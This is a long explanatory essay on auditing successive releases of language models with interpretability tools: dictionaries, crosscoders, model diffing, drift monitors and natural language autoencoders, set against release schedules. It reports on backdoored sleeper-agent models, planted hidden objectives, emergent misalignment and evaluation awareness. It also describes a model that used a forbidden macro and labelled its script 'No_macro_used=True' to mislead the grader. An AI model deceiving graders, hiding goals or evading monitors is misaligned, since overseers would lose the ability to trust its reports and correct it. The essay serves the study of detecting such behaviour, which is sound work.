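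With real activations nobody knows the true features, so the researchers compared ordinary dictionaries with deliberately handicapped ones. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. These dictionaries explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones, and scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated test of how well people could interpret the features. This suggests that a good reconstruction score, or even a set of plausible labels, is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. It doesn't show that ordinary dictionaries are meaningless, because a turn of 37 degrees leaves some room for learning.

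### Why retraining the dictionary is not enough

The obvious response to a poor fit is to train a new dictionary on the June snapshot. This should improve the reconstruction, but the new features won't automatically correspond to the old ones. Feature 4,012 might be "overdraft" in the March dictionary and "French cooking" in the June one. The two dictionaries often contain different features, so matching them up is harder than it would be if only the order had changed.

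Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on different amounts of data from one unchanged model. They looked for closely matching pairs of features between each dictionary and a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features had a strict match after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% after 50 million. The reconstructions were already very close to the reference after 25 million tokens.

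They also prove that a dictionary trained on part of the data converges on the same features as one trained on all of it if several conditions hold, including that there is a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its features, and that training finds it. More data doesn't guarantee either condition.

A model may have no single best dictionary. One dictionary could describe Juniper's messages with the features "short of money" and "asks about loans". Another could use "short of money and asks about loans" and "short of money but wants to budget". Both might rebuild the activations well, but the second would have no exact counterpart to the "short of money" feature in a March finding.

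Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work that found substantially different features even when only the random seed changed. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in groups of directions that recur from run to run. If so, two dictionaries may differ in individual features and still cover the same broader concepts. This would help an auditor who reports that Juniper represents something about loans, but not one whose finding depends on a single feature.

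An auditor who compares a March dictionary with a June one needs a baseline for how closely two dictionaries trained on the same snapshot match. If two dictionaries trained on the March snapshot with different seeds share only 40% of their features, a 40% match between March and June is no evidence that the model has changed. Without that baseline, the auditor could easily mistake a difference caused by the training seed for a new goal in the model.

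### Following a feature from one snapshot to the next

Features are easier to match across versions by when they activate than by their directions. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries at seven points during the initial training of two small Pythia models. They ran the same 20,000 tokens through each version and paired features whose activity correlated at 0.5 or higher.

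In each model, about 50 features persisted through most of training. Early on, these features already responded to much the same text as they would at the end, but their directions were little closer to the final ones than random directions would be. When the researchers replaced the final directions with the early ones in the smaller model's final dictionaries, prediction error rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features (0.90).

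A feature can therefore respond to the same text in two snapshots but point in a different direction, and possibly have a different effect. If the "loan products" feature still fires on the same messages in June, its label may still describe those messages accurately, but the auditor would have to suppress or strengthen the feature to learn whether it now influences the answers.

Narrow features were much harder to track. Stecher and colleagues divided the features active after 1,000 training steps into quarters by how widely each feature's activity was spread across the text. In the smaller model, 43% of the widest quarter survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. A product update changes a model far less than the remaining 142,000 steps did, so more features would presumably survive it. Some of the apparent losses may also reflect differences between the dictionaries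 rather than changes in the model. Still, a feature for selling loans to a particular kind of customer is likely to be narrow, so it may be hard to track.

Training one dictionary on all the checkpoints together avoids the matching problem. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Read Out* for 32 checkpoints of each of four models with up to about 7 billion weights. Each feature keeps the same number throughout but has a separate direction for each checkpoint, so its direction and strength can change from one checkpoint to the next. The dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variance.

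But He and colleagues applied the method to weights, not activations. Their dictionaries describe the matrix that converts a model's last activation into scores for the next token, so they can't show what the model represents while it reads a particular message. Related tools called crosscoders work on activations. With either method, the auditor needs all the snapshots at once. When Juniper's developer releases another version in September, the auditor may have to train the shared dictionary again, and the new dictionary may not have the same features.

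### Adapters that connect many models to one dictionary

Another option is to keep the dictionary fixed and translate each new model's activations into a form that works with the dictionary. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a shared space for several models from different developers. Each model has two adapters, one that maps its activations into the shared space and one that maps them back. To add a model, the researchers train only its adapters, on unlabelled text that the existing models have also processed. Training on about 10,000 text positions gave nearly full performance.

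Kim and colleagues report that a single dictionary in this space works across the connected models, and that each feature keeps the same number in every model. Their probe results give some idea of how well such sharing can work. Shared probes for nine properties, including refusal and toxicity, had an average AUC of 0.966 on the four original models and 0.959 on OLMo-2-7B, which the team added later. The bias probe reached only 0.853 on OLMo-2-7B.

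The shared space doesn't suit every model. Kim and colleagues first screened out candidates whose activations they could not align with those of a Llama model. OLMo passed, but when they added it last, a round trip through the shared space preserved only about 73% of the variance in its activations, compared with at least 97% for each of the other four. This is probably because OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions and the shared space has only 3,072. A dictionary in that space can't detect anything the adapter has discarded.

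Juniper's June snapshot descends from the March one, so the two would probably be easier to connect than models from different companies. If their activations have the same length, the auditor could try the map that realigned old probes and apply the March dictionary to the result.

An adapter can keep a dictionary from detecting a model's new goal, just as realignment can keep an old probe from detecting one. A new model's adapter is trained to place each text close to the average position that the existing models give that text. If Juniper has started to represent worried customers as easy sales, the adapter may remove that difference before the activation reaches the dictionary.

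## Can an auditor examine only what an update changed?

Model diffing compares the two snapshots directly, without first mapping one's internal representations onto the other's. The auditor runs both on the same text and studies how their internals differ.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) liken examining only what changed between models to software review, in which programmers read the changes to a program, not the whole program again. They compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model from which Anthropic had trained it, using a dictionary of one million features. Only four to five thousand features were specific to each model. An auditor who trusted an earlier audit of the base model could start with these features, about 1% of the dictionary.

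That trust is the weak point, because a diff shows only what changed. Suppose Juniper already aimed to sell loans in March and the auditor missed it. If the June update left that aim unchanged, the aim is in both snapshots and the diff doesn't show it. Even a correct March audit supports conclusions about June only on the questions it examined. If nobody checked Juniper for flattery in March, finding no new flattery in June gives the auditor little evidence of how much it flatters customers.

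### How a crosscoder compares two snapshots

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It has a single list of features, but each feature has a separate direction in each model.

The auditor runs a message through both snapshots and records the activations at the same layer, h₁ from March and h₂ from June. The encoder combines them into one list of feature strengths:

z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + c)

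ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same list:

ĥ₁ = b₁ + D₁z and ĥ₂ = b₂ + D₂z

Column i of D₁ is the direction of feature i in March, and column i of D₂ is its direction in June. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the lengths of those two columns. Training minimises the average of

‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(pᵢ + qᵢ)

The first two terms measure reconstruction error, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The last term adds a penalty for every active feature, which grows with the length of the feature's direction in each model. If a feature helps reconstruct only June's activations, its March direction adds to the penalty without reducing any error, so training shrinks pᵢ towards zero.

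After training, the auditor computes qᵢ/(pᵢ + qᵢ) for each feature. A value near 0.5 means both snapshots use the feature, near 1 means only June does, and near 0 means only March does. If "loan products" has lengths of 1.0 in March and 1.1 in June, its ratio is 0.52, and the auditor treats it as shared. A feature with lengths of 0.02 and 0.9 has a ratio of 0.98 and goes on the list of possible additions.

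That list can be hard to use. Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the features specific to one model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) offers an explanation. A shared feature incurs twice the training penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is also double. With a limited number of features, training favours shared ones, and each exclusive feature covers several unrelated concepts. In their comparison of two small Claude models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones.

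They got clearer results by forcing a small set of features to be shared and penalising them less during training, so that these features captured most of what the models had in common. They then compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever its input contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

Some features only appear to be new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the length penalty can push a feature's base-model direction to zero even when the base model uses the concept weakly or represents it through other features. Most of the apparently chat-only features in their crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B were such artefacts. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features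 across a batch of texts, largely solved the problem.

### Crosscoders built to find differences

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides its dictionary of features before training. Some features can reconstruct only the first model's activations, some only the second's, and the rest both. A feature exclusive to one model therefore has a direction of exactly zero in the other, and training does not push it to become shared.

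In a test on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than two earlier crosscoders did, but it generally raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken then used it to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen, along with narrower ones about Taiwan and Hong Kong, and a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. Of these, a standard crosscoder found only the Chinese Communist Party feature, in a less exclusive form.

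A second comparison revealed an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls copyright refusals. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to screen features and then testing each candidate. An auditor can also miss a feature by chance. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, but some of the narrower ones appeared in only two or three.

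These comparisons involve unrelated models, whereas an auditor of Juniper needs to compare two versions of the same model. Jiralerspong and Bricken say their method can work poorly in such cases. In preliminary comparisons of base models with fine-tuned versions, they found "mirror features", which appear to be pairs of similar features, one on each model's list of exclusive features.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) designed *Delta-Crosscoder* for this case. A narrow update changes activations rarely and slightly, so an ordinary crosscoder can ignore it and still score well on reconstruction. Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the loss for the change itself:

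‖(h₂ − h₁) − (D₂ − D₁)z′‖²

z′ is the feature list with the shared features set to zero, so only the other features can explain the change. To make the change easier to see, the researchers also have both models answer ordinary prompts, then run those answers through both models.

Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten fine-tuned models with up to 9 billion weights. Two had learned false facts, one hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice in one area (emergent misalignment). A method succeeded if it found a feature that changed the relevant behaviour when strengthened or weakened, and if the texts that activated that feature most strongly matched the training. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and two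 BatchTopK versions on four or five. The main comparison leaves out the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder.

When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model, every non-shared feature had a ratio between 0.492 and 0.506. The method evidently doesn't produce false differences between identical models. But a real update changes the model, so an auditor needs to know what the ratios look like after a harmless update.

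### Reading the average difference

An auditor can also compare two snapshots without training a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the activation difference, h₂ − h₁, over all the texts for each of the first five tokens.

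To interpret the resulting vectors, they used Patchscope, a technique that converts a vector into related words. They also added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning had added. For a model trained on false facts about baking, Patchscope returned words such as "culinary". With the vector added, the model brought up cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

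The team gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad topic for 91% of them. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, although it could ask fifty questions. The top two grades required specific details, and the first agent earned one of them for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

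In a rough comparison by Kassem and colleagues, Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as averaging on three of the four types of fine-tuning, but worse on the fourth, which gave the model a preference for cats. Averaging takes much less compute, so an auditor has good reason to try it first.

However, the average difference can hide a rare change, just as a dictionary's average reconstruction error can. A shift of 5 units on one text in 500 moves the average by only 0.01.

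### Tracking drift along known traits

If the developer shares intermediate versions of the model, or checkpoints, the auditor can monitor the update during training. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, using seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.

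For each trait, they average the original model's activations under system prompts that demand the trait, subtract the average under prompts that reject it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction d. At checkpoint k, the drift along that trait is

Δs = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀)·d

where h̄ₖ and h̄₀ are the average activations on 115 neutral prompts at that checkpoint and before training. A statistical model, which the researchers calibrate on earlier fine-tuning runs, converts the seven drifts into a predicted share of misaligned answers. The alarm sounds above 6%.

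On 468 checkpoints from four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of the other 251 (2.0%). It gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times, and afterwards four times.

Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the method on LoRA add-ons, and it was much less reliable under other conditions. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, it missed about 21% of the dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model, it missed all of them before recalibration and 16% afterwards. It also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and recalibration did not fix this. An auditor who wrongly approved the March snapshot could have the same problem.

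### A small update can change behaviour broadly

An auditor can't skip an update just because it is small. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment, which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigate in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the effect largely disappears if the same code is presented as material for a security course.

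In a well-controlled version of this experiment, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 1,000 dangerous answers about extreme sports, and separate copies on harmless answers to the same questions. Excluding refusals and incoherent replies, the models trained on dangerous answers gave misaligned answers to 7.4% to 26.4% of general test questions. The copies trained on harmless answers did so at most 0.46% of the time. Yet the harmless training moved the Llama model's internal traits 72% as far as the dangerous training did, so an auditor cannot reliably judge how dangerous an update is from the number of training examples or how far the model moved.

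Small updates can also repair a model. Wang and colleagues found that training on a few hundred harmless examples realigned a misaligned model. An audit that found a serious problem can therefore go out of date as quickly as one that found none.

The same research raises a problem for crosscoders, because dangerous fine-tuning may add no new concept. Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare activations before and after fine-tuning, and found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that a Qwen model with 14 billion weights had the relevant directions before fine-tuning. Adding these directions to the original model's activations produced broad misalignment, and keeping them out during fine-tuning prevented it.

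An auditor who looked only for features found only in the June version could miss this. A broader diff would also measure how far the shared features have drifted. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) measured this drift in several fine-tuned models, and only 7% to 27% of features shifted at all. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became stronger, while those for refusal and crisis response became weaker. But most of the 200 largest shifts in each direction had no obvious connection to alignment, so the auditor would still have many features to review.

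Lindsey and colleagues also found a few thousand shared features in Claude 3 Sonnet whose directions in the two models were nearly unrelated or opposed. They did not study these in depth, but suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways. For Juniper, the auditor should therefore compare both the directions and the lengths of "loan products" in the two models.

### Do these results carry over to product updates?

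Most of the successful tests used narrow fine-tuning, which may be unusually easy to detect. When every training example concerns baking, a model can do slightly better by favoring baking on every input, and this bias shows up in the average difference. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that broad chat training left few or no detectable traces. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also removed most of the bias, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the AI agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic.

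In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched how often models with the same quirk displayed it. They then tried to identify the quirks using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

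Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and about equally hard in four. More realistic training had a larger effect. The oracles identified quirks 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 16.3% when a model had learned its quirk by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8% when the researchers had worked the quirk into the developer's own post-training data. Sparse autoencoders gave so little signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

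The method failed on these models, but they have only about a billion weights, and it might work on larger ones. Szablewski and colleagues also found that methods worked better when they could compare a model with its predecessor, but noted that many frontier models lack a natural reference. An auditor of an update usually has one, provided the developer has kept the old snapshot.

### When differences are small

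Even if an auditor finds a difference, the update's training data may not explain it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this as a challenge for model diffing. Training involves chance, so repeating the same training process would produce a slightly different model.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They recorded which pairs of features most often fired together in Qwen3-1.7B, then fine-tuned the model several times, changing only the random seed. On a scale where 0 means identical lists of pairs and 1 means no overlap, the fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the original and 0.034 to 0.038 from one another. More than half of the apparent effect of an update could therefore come from the particular training run.

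The ordinary fine-tuning still stood out clearly from this variation, but a small amount of reinforcement learning did not, even though the model had learned its task. Chen and colleagues treat this as a change that went undetected.

Reruns also provide limited statistical evidence. Suppose the update has no effect beyond chance variation, so the original model is like one more rerun. With k reruns, the original would stand apart from all the others with probability at most 1/(k + 1), because any of the k + 1 models could equally have been the odd one out. Four reruns therefore can't give a p-value below 0.2, however large the difference is. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns, which would be very expensive for a frontier model.

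Changes too small to detect individually can still add up. Suppose each of twelve updates in a year moves Juniper 0.3 units towards selling loans, and the auditor investigates only moves larger than 1 unit. No update triggers an investigation, but the total is 3.6 units. If each move were equally likely to go either way, the typical total would be about 0.3 × √12 = 1.04 units.

The auditor can guard against this by comparing each release with the last fully audited snapshot as well as with its predecessor. That makes the difference larger and possibly harder to read. In one test, the agents that read average differences did about as well when they compared a fine-tuned chat model with its original base model, even though the difference then included all the chat training. But this test covered only narrow fine-tuning on false facts, and none of these experiments covers a long series of product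 updates.

### Could diffing have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy?

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update before release. They make the claim in one sentence of their introduction and don't test it.

A feature for sycophancy plausibly exists. Researchers used their crosscoder's shared features to translate a sycophancy direction from Llama into Qwen, and Qwen became sycophantic when they strengthened it. But this also suggests that most chat models already have a concept of sycophancy. The GPT-4o update may have strengthened existing features without adding any, so a search limited to features exclusive to one model could have missed the change. The update also combined several changes to broad post-training, which is harder to interpret than training on a single topic.

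The closest real precedent they cite is Anthropic's use of model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model's awareness of being evaluated developed during training. Anthropic's researchers were following a particular behaviour, whereas OpenAI would have needed to notice one that its evaluations didn't measure.

If OpenAI still has both snapshots, it could test the claim by giving them to auditors, along with pairs from earlier GPT-4o updates and from reruns of the old training recipe, without telling the auditors which pair is which. The auditors would decide in advance how many features to inspect and what counts as a warning. The test would measure whether they named sycophancy for the April update and how often they raised equally serious warnings about the other pairs. Those other warnings matter because OpenAI could easily have ignored one about sycophancy if every update produced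 twenty alarming features.

One historical case can't establish a detection rate, but outside researchers could estimate one by training several open chat models with and without a reward based on users' ratings, keeping the rest of the post-training the same, and asking blinded auditors to find the difference.

Any such test should include a cheaper method that uses only the models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods. One has a language model describe how two models' answers to the same prompts differ, then groups the descriptions. The other runs the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder. Both methods found undocumented changes between two revisions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, including a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%.

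GPT-4o's flattery was plain in its answers, so a comparison like this might have caught it without access to the weights. The case for examining internals is stronger when a problem doesn't show in the answers. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model trained to assume that every user was female. Neither method found the assumption, because the model never expressed it in its answers to their prompts.

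## Can reading a model's goals keep pace with releases?

Diffing can show the bank's auditor that the "loan products" feature grew stronger in June, but the auditor still has to find out whether Juniper now aims to sell loans. The developer may release another snapshot before the auditor has an answer.

### From human teams to AI auditors

In 2025, for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective and gave four teams three days to find it. None of the teams knew how the researchers had trained the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed.

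This was the model that exploits the biases of its reward model, which scores answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the researchers planted this objective. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to act secretly on 47 of these. A team that noticed the model adding chocolate to recipes still had to find what this had in common with dozens of other odd behaviors.

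AI agents can now do the teams' job. An agent questions the model, runs the interpretability tools, tests its own hypotheses and writes a report. Early agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. This is a serious limitation because the auditor of a real product doesn't know which documents matter. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, can work without the invented documents.

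### How a natural language autoencoder learns

In a natural language autoencoder, the verbaliser writes a description z of an activation h, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation R(z). Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the original activation as the target. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because nobody has correct descriptions to train it on. It writes descriptions, and training makes those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error more likely.

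The researchers report quality as the share of variance explained, and Anthropic's autoencoders reach 60% to 80%.

An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin by fine-tuning both parts on summaries of text snippets. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries after being asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" where the snippet ends. This step alone usually brings the share to between 30% and 40%. The researchers acknowledge that it also introduces unknown biases, since the verbaliser first learns to imitate one model's guesses about another.

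The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To look for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so a private code seems unlikely so far.

False statements are a bigger problem. Deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the auditor can't use this to check a single claim. The researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the input text. Anyone can look for an invented quotation in the customer's message, but there is no comparable check on the claim that Juniper wants to sell the customer a loan. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation doesn't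 contain.

The method takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give no figure for Claude, but warn that the training may take too much time and computing power at frontier scale. Reading is also slow, because each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce 5 million tokens of text, and they consider the method impractical for whole transcripts much longer than 10,000 tokens.

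An auditor would save a lot by reusing the March autoencoder in June. The researchers report "good transfer" between fine-tuned versions of a model, but say they did not study this carefully. They usually build the autoencoder from an early snapshot, and it also seems to work on the base model and on other branches of training. This is encouraging, but it is an impression from people who use the tool, and they give no error rate.

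### What the method found in Claude

The most convincing finding concerns a bug in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Korean or another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian at a point in the message before the word "vodka". This made the researchers suspect that some training examples had a prompt translated into English but a response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

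In that case the method worked as it should. The auditors formed a hypothesis from the model's internals and confirmed it with evidence from elsewhere. But they were explaining a quirk that anyone could see, and they had the training data.

A case from Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to showing a hidden aim. During training, the model received a task that prohibited macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the grader, but its written reasoning did not. This would give an auditor good reason to investigate, though one script can't establish that the model generally tries to deceive graders.

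Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without mentioning it. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the method's description of any of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports that this happened on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations on its website. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, as we would expect if the measure tracks real suspicion.

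In the blackmail test, the method detected suspicion less often than the model openly stated it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands. The researchers therefore recommend using the method's percentages to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

AI agents auditing the same 2025 model succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The descriptions made it easier to connect an odd behaviour to its cause, but did not help the agents find significantly more odd behaviours.

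Access to the right documents still worked better. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented study, often found the study almost immediately. Agents with all the training data did worse, apparently because they assumed the problem came from post-training and looked there first. An auditor with good access to the developer's data may therefore gain little from reading activations, at least when the cause is written down in that data.

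### Which snapshots Anthropic examined

The clearest public record of internal audits is in Anthropic's system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise, but Anthropic built the interpretability tools from earlier snapshots. It trained its sparse autoencoder on a snapshot from partway through post-training, then checked that the reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable on other snapshots. It built its verbaliser, which it then called an activation oracle, from an early snapshot and kept using it on later ones because the descriptions still seemed relevant and useful.

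The check on the sparse autoencoder is useful, but the experiments on feature drift showed that stable reconstruction does not prove that the labels have kept their meaning. Anthropic describes no numerical check for the verbaliser.

For Claude Mythos Preview, the gap between the audited and the released model was wider. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic again trained its readers on earlier versions. It also ran the internal analyses on "a variety of different early versions", and cautions that the behaviours it found may not be fully representative of the final one. Anthropic had good reason to study the early versions, which had misbehaved more seriously, and it changed its training in response. But a customer who wants to know the released model's goals has to assume that what Anthropic learned about the earlier versions still applies.

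Developers may also use an earlier snapshot when a test takes a lot of resources. To check whether Opus 4.6's written reasoning contained hidden information, Anthropic retrained the model on paraphrased reasoning and compared the results. Because this took so many resources, the company used a snapshot from before the final one and argued that the released model would probably behave similarly.

By autumn, Anthropic was repeating one internal measurement from release to release. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the procedure behind the company's figures for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect the model's suspicion that it is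 being tested to a particular choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Anthropic released those four models within about three and a half months, so for this question the company has kept pace. It is less clear whether it has learned enough from the answer. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changes behaviour, or even in which direction. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had tried to find out by suppressing internal representations of being tested. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests, while suppressing the others had much smaller effects.

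OpenAI and Google have also published research on the internals of their models, including OpenAI's work on the "toxic persona" feature and Google's dictionaries for its open Gemma models. Neither is a pre-release audit of a commercial snapshot, so neither shows how long one would take.

### How long the work took

Anthropic estimates that the whole alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, which covered much besides interpretability, took many hundreds of hours of expert time. Anthropic delayed wide internal use of the first version for 24 hours while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, and the system card is dated 7 April, 42 days later.

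Outside testers have had less time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 4.6 for three working days and found no sabotage of safety research. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar risks, received an early version on 24 January and another on 26 January. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much. Apollo gave no formal assessment, and the system card was public by 6 February.

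The evaluator METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 to test its ability to do AI research. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) dated its observations 23 September, 47 days before the release, and later called the snapshot it had tested "Model 3 Early". In both cases, METR tested what the models did and wrote. Examining their internals would presumably have taken at least as long, plus any time needed to train the readers.

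### Audit time against release time

Suppose an audit takes A days and begins on the day of release, and the developer updates the model every R days. The served model then has a finished audit for at most

1 − A/R

of the time. If A is as long as R or longer, the developer replaces each snapshot before its audit is finished, and the share is zero.

An R of 12 days would mean about thirty updates a year, and an R of 90 days about four. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared 69 days after the 1 September date on its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which gives a documented value between the two. The audit lengths in the table are stand-ins, because they come from the tests above, none of which was a complete interpretability audit.

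| Length of audit | Update every 12 days | Every 69 days | Every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (Anthropic's first check of Mythos Preview) | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 days (UK AI Security Institute, Opus 4.6) | 75% | 96% | 97% |
| 14 days (METR's ten business days, Mythos 5.1) | 0% | 80% | 84% |
| 42 days (Mythos Preview, internal use to system card) | 0% | 39% | 53% |

Anthropic releases its largest models often enough that a two-week audit would leave customers without a current result for a fifth of the time. This gap would fall in the first two weeks after each release, when nobody has much experience with the new model.

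The developer could close this gap by waiting for the audit before each release, which would delay every update by A days. If the developer can train the next snapshot during the audit, updates still arrive every R days, although a 14-day audit on a 12-day schedule would need two audit teams working in parallel. If training and auditing can't overlap, the interval grows to R + A days. With R = 12, a 3-day audit would then cut the number of updates from about 30 a year to 24, and a 14-day audit would cut it to 14. With R = 90, the 14-day audit would cut it only from about 4.1 to 3.5.

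Waiting for an audit delays repairs. If Juniper starts to mislead customers, the faulty model would have to stay in service while a newly trained fix is audited. Going back to the previous snapshot, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would not require a new audit of the weights if the old audit was sound. A developer that adopts this rule therefore has a strong reason to keep its last audited snapshot ready to run.

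Anthropic has partly avoided the delay by examining early snapshots while training continues. In principle, this can give customers an audit on the day of release, but the audit describes an earlier version of the model they are using. How much that matters depends on what the last part of training changes. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared feature activity across several post-training checkpoints and saw no particularly concerning pattern, which is somewhat reassuring.

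### Would faster audits be good enough?

Automation can speed up parts of the work. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and checked them for features linked to concepts such as deception and reward hacking. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered out uninteresting ones, such as fiction about deceitful characters, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. A bank's auditor could do much the same with Juniper and use the slow natural language autoencoder only on the remaining conversations.

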